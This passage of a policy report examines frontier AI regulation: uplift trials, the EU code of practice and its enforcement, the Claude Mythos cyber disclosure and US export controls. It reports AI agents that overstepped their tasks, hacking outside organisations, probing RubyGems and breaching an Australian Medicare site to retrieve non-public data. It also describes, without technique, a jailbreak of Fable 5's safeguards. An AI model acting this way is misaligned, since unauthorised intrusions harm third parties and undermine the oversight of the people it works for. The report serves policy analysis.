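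Rerunning a company's own test helps catch scoring mistakes, but a different test by different people is more useful because it is less likely to share the original's flaws. For the same reason, legislators shouldn't count two companies' activations as separate evidence if both relied on the same test. Suppose two companies each activate for 60% of harmless models, and both have now activated for models of similar ability. If their tests were fully independent, the probability of danger would rise from 5% to 8.6%, above the break-even point. If both relied on the same virology questions, it might stay close to 6.6%. Anthropic and OpenAI both use SecureBio's questions and consult its experts, so their biological findings overlap considerably.

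A good outside uplift trial could change the estimate much more. Suppose the trial finds a large effect for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the probability of danger is 6.6% after an activation, a positive result would raise it to about 36%, and a negative one would lower it to 1.5%. A positive result would then justify the stricter rule in the earlier example, while a negative one wouldn't justify even the lighter rule. Hong and colleagues' trial was not this decisive, but a larger one, or one with tasks that more novices could finish, might be.

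How independent outside testing is depends on its terms, though. Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio tested OpenAI's models before release, but their results appeared in OpenAI's own system cards. Anthropic's own system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists work by the UK AI Security Institute and by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results. Hong and colleagues were more independent of the developers. They registered their main measure in advance and published a result that few people expected. However, one of their two named funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers. The Forum advised on parts of the study's design but did not control it.

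Good trials are also slow. METR says that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, and that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. It suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can still be trusted. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which a government could easily afford, and METR thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Twice-yearly trials work only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, so an open-weight model would need its trial before release.

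## What the EU code of practice tells regulators and what it tells the public

Developers that follow the European Union's code of practice have to send much of what their public announcements leave out to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The AI Office receives full test results, the methods behind them and samples of a model's answers, while the public gets a summary at most.

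### Duties first, details later

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, when there was little good evidence about what the most capable models could help people do. Under the Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Legislators left it to a code of practice to specify which tests to run and how much risk was too much. Independent experts wrote the code with nearly 1,000 participants, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

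The law could come before the evidence because its definitions don't require proof that any model is dangerous. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, whatever those can do. Under the main test, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. A company can contest this by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

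The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training), its training data and the computation used. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. This power partly answers Newsom's objection that small models may be just as dangerous. But a small model that was very good at designing pathogens and mediocre at everything else might still avoid designation, because it might not count as general-purpose or as equivalent to the most advanced models.

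If the computing threshold goes out of date, the Commission must amend it. It can do so through secondary legislation, without a new statute.

The code came out on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, a delay that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls a grace period. For models already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

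The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for makers of systemic-risk models. The final version has ten, though its duties aren't necessarily lighter. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote with Kolt the 2024 proposal to report dangerous findings to government but not to the public, was a vice-chair of another. Like that proposal, the code gives officials far more information than it gives the public.

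### What a signatory does

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

A signatory first writes a safety framework with capability thresholds, which the code calls systemic risk tiers. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This estimate could be very useful to legislators, because they often need years to pass a major law.

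Next, the company identifies the risks of a particular model. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

It must also look for other risks, such as those to infrastructure or privacy. For each risk, it describes how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" instead of a number.

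The company's tests must be at least state of the art, and its testers must try as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a relevant attacker would. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. That is more time than companies usually have before a release, but half the length of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Independent testers must also test the model, unless the company looks for qualified ones and finds none, or the model is no riskier than an older one.

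The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. Its risk tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If it can't conclude that the risks are acceptable, it has promised not to proceed until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again. SB 53 has no rule like this, although a company may have written one into its own framework.

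The AI Office should have a *Model Report* by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The company must report all test results that bear on systemic risk, how it ran and scored the tests, any comparison with human scores, and how risky the model would be without safeguards. It must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

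Five samples can easily miss grading errors. If a company wrongly marked 5% of a model's answers as failures, five random samples would include at least one of those mistakes only about 23% of the time, while 50 would include one about 92% of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger set, and it probably should whenever a result is close to a threshold.

The company updates the report if something undermines the report's reasoning, and in most cases at least every six months for its most capable models. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to start the reporting period.

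### What stays confidential

Companies give the AI Office their full frameworks. They may redact a Model Report only where national security laws that bind them require it, and an incident report only as far as other EU law requires. The national security exception could matter for American developers. For example, if US law keeps secret the results of the government's tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, the AI Office may never see them.

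Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. This covers much of what companies send to the Office, so what the public learns depends mostly on what the companies publish themselves.

A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or is commercially sensitive, and the code doesn't require it to list what it removed. A company could probably comply by announcing that a model had not reached its biology tier, without giving any scores.

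The public may learn more from outside evaluators. After releasing a model, a company must usually give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, provided they follow rules such as not misusing confidential data. The company can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days, and by longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. CERT/CC sets a similar deadline for software flaws, but under the code the evaluator decides whether to publish.

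### Proportionality and precaution in the text

The code's preamble states that scrutiny, and especially the level of detail in documents, "should be proportionate to the systemic risks". In practice, companies run light, often automated tests during development and a full assessment before release. Small companies can send shorter reports. The code also applies marginal risk reasoning to theft. It doesn't require a company to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain very little.

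The code makes a more debatable concession for "similarly safe or safer" models. A model qualifies for a given risk if it scores no higher than an older reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and nothing else suggests that it is more dangerous. The company can then skip outside testing for that risk. If the model qualifies more generally, the company needn't publish a summary either.

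The reference model can be any model that was on the market before July 2025, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. So OpenAI's o3, despite its virology score, could in principle be a reference model for biology even if it never went through the code's full assessment. Someone who thinks o3 already added considerable risk would not find a comparison with it reassuring.

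Officials also use proportionality to interpret the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the commitment on who in a company should manage risk. It considers both proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read a law so that it achieves its purpose. These principles can conflict. For example, the code suggests that the executive who monitors risk shouldn't also run research or product development. This separation is more burdensome for a small company but just as useful there.

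The preamble also calls for precaution, particularly for risks that nobody can yet assess fully because the data are missing or poor. It says companies should therefore extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, as well as look at what has already happened. It doesn't tell them to hold back a model whenever the evidence is thin.

The safety margin and the duty to justify a release probably make more difference. They put some of the burden of proof on the developer, without requiring it to show that a model is harmless. Since the developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, the effect of these requirements depends largely on whether the AI Office challenges weak justifications.

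### Who signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Signing is voluntary and makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

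Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either. Any of these companies that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU must still comply with the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does. The AI Office may therefore find it hardest to compare evidence about some of the models it has the least power to act on, such as DeepSeek's open-weight models.

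### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. But the AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July.

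Legislators amended the AI Act just before enforcement began, but they kept the 10^25 presumption and mainly changed other parts of the Act. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that makers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* called the requests the Commission's first use of its new powers. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that they covered how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing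 and how they monitor models after release.

By then OpenAI had already reported a serious incident to the AI Office, the July hack of Hugging Face. But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an earlier incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it couldn't confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and Euractiv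 suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty narrowly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the company had to report the Hugging Face hack but that future incidents might fall outside the rules.

The Commission's tone sharpened on September 11, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Five days later OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Regnier's warning may have prompted this, but journalists and researchers were also pressing the company.

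In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, including three that Anthropic's model had accessed without authorisation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

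The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes them. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to her that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. If Gori's doubts are justified, the AI Office would have the least power during testing, when a warning would be most useful.

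None of these reports describes a fine, a recall or an order to hand over a model for testing. The scientific panel, whose alerts could bring more models under the Act, met in person for the first time on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### Fuller reports to a regulator, or thinner ones to everyone

California requires less detail than the EU code but gives more of what it requires to the public:

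| Evidence | EU AI Office | EU public | Californian public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a new model | All relevant results, methods and samples | High-level description, where the code requires one | Summary of results from large developers |
| What companies may leave out | What national security law forbids them to share | Anything that would weaken safeguards or is commercially sensitive | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details, normally with an explanation |
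| Serious incidents | Company's report within two to 15 days | No report required by the code | Anonymised annual report from 2027 |

California's regulator has an advantage over the EU's with models that companies use only internally, because it receives regular summaries of their risks. The code requires a Model Report only when a company puts a model on the market, though the company must then describe how it has used the model and plans to develop it over the next six months.

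California considered the Hugging Face hack below its reporting threshold, but OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. The code counts a serious cyberattack as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so it is better at collecting this kind of warning. But the RubyGems case shows how much a confidential system still relies on a company's own judgement.

Public documents also let outsiders check whether companies keep their promises. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI in California, which Forlini reported, relied on the company's public commitments. A European watchdog group can use the AI Office's new complaint tool, but it can't compare a confidential Model Report with the framework the company promised to follow.

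### Which helps a legislature more?

Suppose legislators want to know whether 10^25 operations is a sensible threshold, and the AI Office has Model Reports on 40 models above it, 30 of which show no worrying ability. Because the reports describe the test methods, officials could judge whether the tests were good enough to support that finding, and perhaps propose a higher threshold. California's summaries would be a much weaker basis, because companies use different tests and don't have to publish enough detail for anyone to compare them.

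Even the full reports cover only models that the Act already covers, so they can show that the threshold includes harmless models but not how many dangerous ones it leaves out. To find that out, legislators would need government tests of smaller models, alerts from the scientific panel or work by independent researchers.

The EU's arrangement has the advantage that the Commission both receives the reports and proposes new EU laws, so the people who draft a revision can know what the tests found. But the European Parliament and national governments have to vote on it, and the code has no procedure for showing them the reports. If the Commission cited confidential results to support a stricter rule, they would have to trust its interpretation, because independent scientists couldn't check it. Californian legislators can ask any expert about the information they get, though they get less of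 it.

The EU's fuller reports are probably the better starting point for revising a law, provided the AI Office turns them into something legislators can use. Each year it could publish how many models had reached a worrying level of ability for each risk, how many had skipped outside testing, and how often its staff had disagreed with a company's conclusion. It would first have to put the results on a common scale, since every company defines its own tiers. Only someone who had seen the test methods could do this well. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might sometimes guess which company a figure referred to, which could embarrass the company but would hardly help anyone build a weapon.

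## Whether disclosure led to proportionate rules after Claude Mythos

In early 2026 Anthropic found that its new model could break into software better than nearly all human experts. The company disclosed the finding although no federal law required it to, and no federal official had clear power to hold such a model back. Within ten weeks, the administration, which opposed AI licensing, had used export controls to force two of the company's models off the market.

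| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | A leak reveals the model | 12 before |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, and officials warn bank chiefs | 0 |
| May 13 | House members write to the National Cyber Director | 36 |
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on early access | 56 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 63 |
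| June 12 | Export controls lead Anthropic to withdraw both | 66 |
| July 1 | Both models return | 85 |
| August 1 | Deadline for the order's classified benchmark | 116 |

### The leak and the announcement

The public first learned of Claude Mythos through an accidental leak. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could search. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to let defenders use it first. Since Anthropic had already written this warning, the leak probably brought the news forward by a couple of weeks without changing it much.

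Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

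Anthropic gave details only of flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April. On April 7, however, nobody outside the company could check the total of "thousands", which House members later repeated.

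### What the British testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the institute has run cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones on the same tasks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level hacking puzzles 73% of the time. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

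Puzzles test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It finished the whole attack in three of those attempts, which no model had done before.

The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it network access. The institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Mythos Preview also failed to finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the office computers rather than the industrial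 equipment.

This claim was narrower than Anthropic's and more useful to a legislator. It suggests that a small hospital or water company had more reason to worry than a large bank.

### Bankers first, then Congress

US officials started with the large banks. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)). The briefing was private, and Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that the chief executives of five banks attended. Smaller banks presumably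 had to rely on press reports.

On May 13, five weeks after Mythos was disclosed, 35 House members from both parties, led by Bob Latta and Doris Matsui, wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), they asked him to bring agencies and companies together to plan for a surge in newly discovered software flaws, to widen trusted defenders' access to the models, and to advise on how the government could support software companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which counted 32 signers, reported that these defensive tools included OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as well as Mythos.

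The lawmakers responded to a dangerous capability by asking for more people to have supervised access to it. This fits the argument for resilience that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would make later in the year. When a model finds flaws faster than companies can fix them, companies need more people to fix them, and banning the model would not provide those people.

Representative Josh Gottheimer objected to limits on sharing what Claude Mythos had found. Restricted access does have a weakness here, because if a partner finds a flaw in software that thousands of other organisations use, those organisations stay exposed until somebody tells them. Disclosure deadlines such as CERT/CC's 45 days limit that exposure, but they depend on flaws arriving at a rate people can handle.

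The president had already acted by June 4, when a Google vice president testified at a House subcommittee hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026)).

### A voluntary order

The administration had considered going further. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Hassett suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Trump planned to sign an order in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony. David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly objected by phone, according to an article in Lawfare. Some people feared that the order would slow American companies in the race with China, while others feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement. The order Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30.

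The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, much as the House members had asked. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. It expressly does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

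As written, the order was a proportionate response. It put a light burden on developers, its planned tests covered the danger that Anthropic and the British testers had demonstrated, and small organisations could get some help. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted it as a sign of little appetite for regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Officials had until August 1 to design the tests and the framework, but Anthropic released its next models a week after the signing.

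### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on June 9, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted defenders.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

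Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

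Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the marginal risk from the bypass was close to zero. The company had an interest in this result, but others can rerun the comparison.

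The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 from June 26, and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to test them. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

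### How early the warning came

Defenders had 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the day anyone could sign up for a model with the same kind of ability, which came with safeguards. This gave them a head start they would not have had if the company had simply put Mythos Preview on sale.

In a later round of tests by the AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same as the original Mythos Preview. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it six times and also completed the industrial simulation that the original had failed to complete. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but one company's restraint evidently couldn't keep this ability scarce for long. Researchers have also reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about flaws with open-weight systems, according to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations.

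Sixty-three days is very little time for a legislature. To have a statute in force by June, lawmakers would have had to respond to the public evidence of a trend before the announcement. OpenAI had given a model its High cybersecurity rating in February, and in about a year models had gone from solving none of the British institute's expert puzzles to solving most of them. This evidence couldn't show which company would make the leap in capability or in which month, but lawmakers didn't need to know either to write a law on testing and emergency powers.

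How much of the good came from telling the public is harder to judge. Anthropic could have reported flaws to software makers and given defenders the model without announcing anything, and it was already talking to US officials. The announcement probably helped people outside those conversations most, such as the House members and the security staff of companies that were not partners. It also alarmed some people, and cyber experts dismissed the panic as premature, according to another article in Lawfare.

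### What independent testing changed

The British evaluation is the best evidence in the episode, yet it had little visible effect on American policy. The bankers met before the institute published its results. The House letter relied on Anthropic's own count of flaws. Trump's order cites no test but directs the government to build its own. It puts the National Security Agency in charge of that test instead of the civilian office that had been evaluating frontier models. Officials may have read the British results in private and been reassured that Anthropic wasn't exaggerating.

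Testing had more influence in June, but oddly, one report of a narrow bypass three days after Fable 5's release apparently outweighed all the testing done before it. According to Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before the release. None had found a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

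Anthropic had warned at the launch that narrow bypasses were likely, and it believes every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. If nearly every model has such a weakness, finding one in Fable 5 should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the danger. A single successful bypass can rightly outweigh many failed attempts if it shows something new, so officials needed to know whether this one gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models.

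Tests probably helped to end the ban. By Anthropic's account, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applied to the old safeguards, the department had restricted a model whose defences its own experts rated highly. A rule requiring officials to consult those experts before imposing a ban, or within a day or two afterwards, might have avoided most of the disruption.

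### Was the order proportionate?

Withdrawing a model while somebody checks an alarming report can be sensible. In an example with invented numbers, withdrawal does 1 unit of harm a day, and a serious bypass would let attackers do 50. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the bypass has more than a 2% chance of being serious. On these numbers, officials who put the chance at 10% on June 12 would have been right to withdraw the model.

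Suppose officials then learn that older models can do the same things, which would be true of 5% of serious bypasses and 90% of minor ones. The chance that the bypass is serious falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and each further day offline does more harm than it prevents. Anthropic published a version of this comparison on the night of the order. The controls stayed for another 18 days, some of which the company spent building and testing the new filter. Unless the government had other evidence, the order was much easier to justify on its first night than in its second week.

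The export-control order was also poorly matched to the danger. It restricted foreigners' access, but a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using the model. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and only a few users, all trusted defenders. Those defenders lost access for two weeks to a tool that the June 2 order was meant to help them get.

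Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't very worried by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. But two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit a release too, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. No reasons were published, so outsiders can't tell whether officials made a sincere mistake or acted on a grudge.

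### Licensing without a licensing law

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of trusted partners. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, recounts these events and concludes that no single step created a licensing regime, "but together they amount to one". Conner developed the point in Lawfare in October (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). By then the administration had finished its voluntary framework but not published it.

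Conner argues that a programme isn't voluntary if companies have seen what happened to the last company that refused. OpenAI had no legal duty to hold back GPT-5.6, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, agrees with the progressive centre that the order is an involuntary preapproval regime. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made by intervening in particular companies without clear rules. The Brennan Center (2026) thought the "chaotic" ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

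"Licensing" may be too generous a word. A licence applicant knows the standard, gets a decision with reasons and can usually appeal, whereas developers in the summer of 2026 had no public standard to meet. But in both cases the models were on general release within weeks, faster than would be possible under many licensing systems. The administration may also have been right to want to examine GPT-5.6 first. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

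People who think disclosure worked can call this a qualified success. Within three months of a company's announcement, an administration that had promised to keep out of the industry's way was examining the most capable models before their public release, something legislators had talked about doing for years. But these examinations depend on who is in office and whom they favor. Conner imagines officials secretly naming only one of the political parties a "trusted partner" before an election, and nothing in the published rules would prevent that.

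The government's response to these disclosures may also make the next company less candid. Anthropic described a dangerous ability in detail, and nine weeks later the government pulled a safeguarded version of a similar model over a minor bypass. OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do and had to postpone its launch. Another developer might conclude that it should tell the government as little as possible. Both companies kept cooperating, but they had little choice while the threat of export controls remained.

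### What Congress did

Congress passed no law on frontier models in response. The Congressional Research Service's July overview mentions only proposed and draft bills on testing them. Conner's August article also mentions the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both recently introduced at the time. In early December, VandeHei and Allen still reported no new legislation.

That absence explains much of what the executive did. According to another Just Security article, the president could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new one. So the administration wrote a voluntary order, and it used an export law when it wanted to compel a company. Other jurisdictions weren't much better prepared. California's SB 53 gives the state no power to block a model, and the EU's enforcement powers began only in August.

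Anthropic and its critics in Washington roughly agree that the government lacked a clear legal process for restricting models. Anthropic had said before the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and on June 12 it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. A time limit would have mattered most in June, because officials would have had to defend the order again once the comparison with other models was available.

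Such a law would also need a trigger. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The scale rates a bypass by how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could find it. The bypass in the Amazon report would score very low on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests are right.

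Legislators should examine that first criterion carefully before adopting it. The companies count weaker AI models among the existing tools, whereas SB 53 leaves foundation models out of its comparison. On the companies' scale, a bypass that would have been alarming in April could score low by autumn because competitors had caught up. Their catching up is a good reason not to punish one developer for the bypass, but it would not make the public any safer.

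The June order also selects models only by their cyber abilities. If a developer announced that its model helped novices make a pathogen, neither the classified benchmark nor the definition of a covered model would apply to that finding.

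## What withholding findings does to timely and legitimate regulation

Anthropic chose to tell the public about Claude Mythos, but others were less forthcoming in 2026. The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites in June. In the United States, the administration reportedly told the government's testers to stop publishing their findings on leading models.

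When a company keeps a finding to itself, nobody in government can act on it, and any rule it might have led to comes later. Officials can still act in time on a finding that the government withholds, but the people affected by their decision can't tell whether it was justified. Legislators may not learn of the finding in either case, because officials who know about a danger don't necessarily tell them.

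### The Medicare breach

The agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. In November a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order.

Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

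OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs after the Hugging Face hack. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12 but didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI had meant to give a detailed account once it finished investigating, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Sam Altman met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September and reportedly did not mention the breach.

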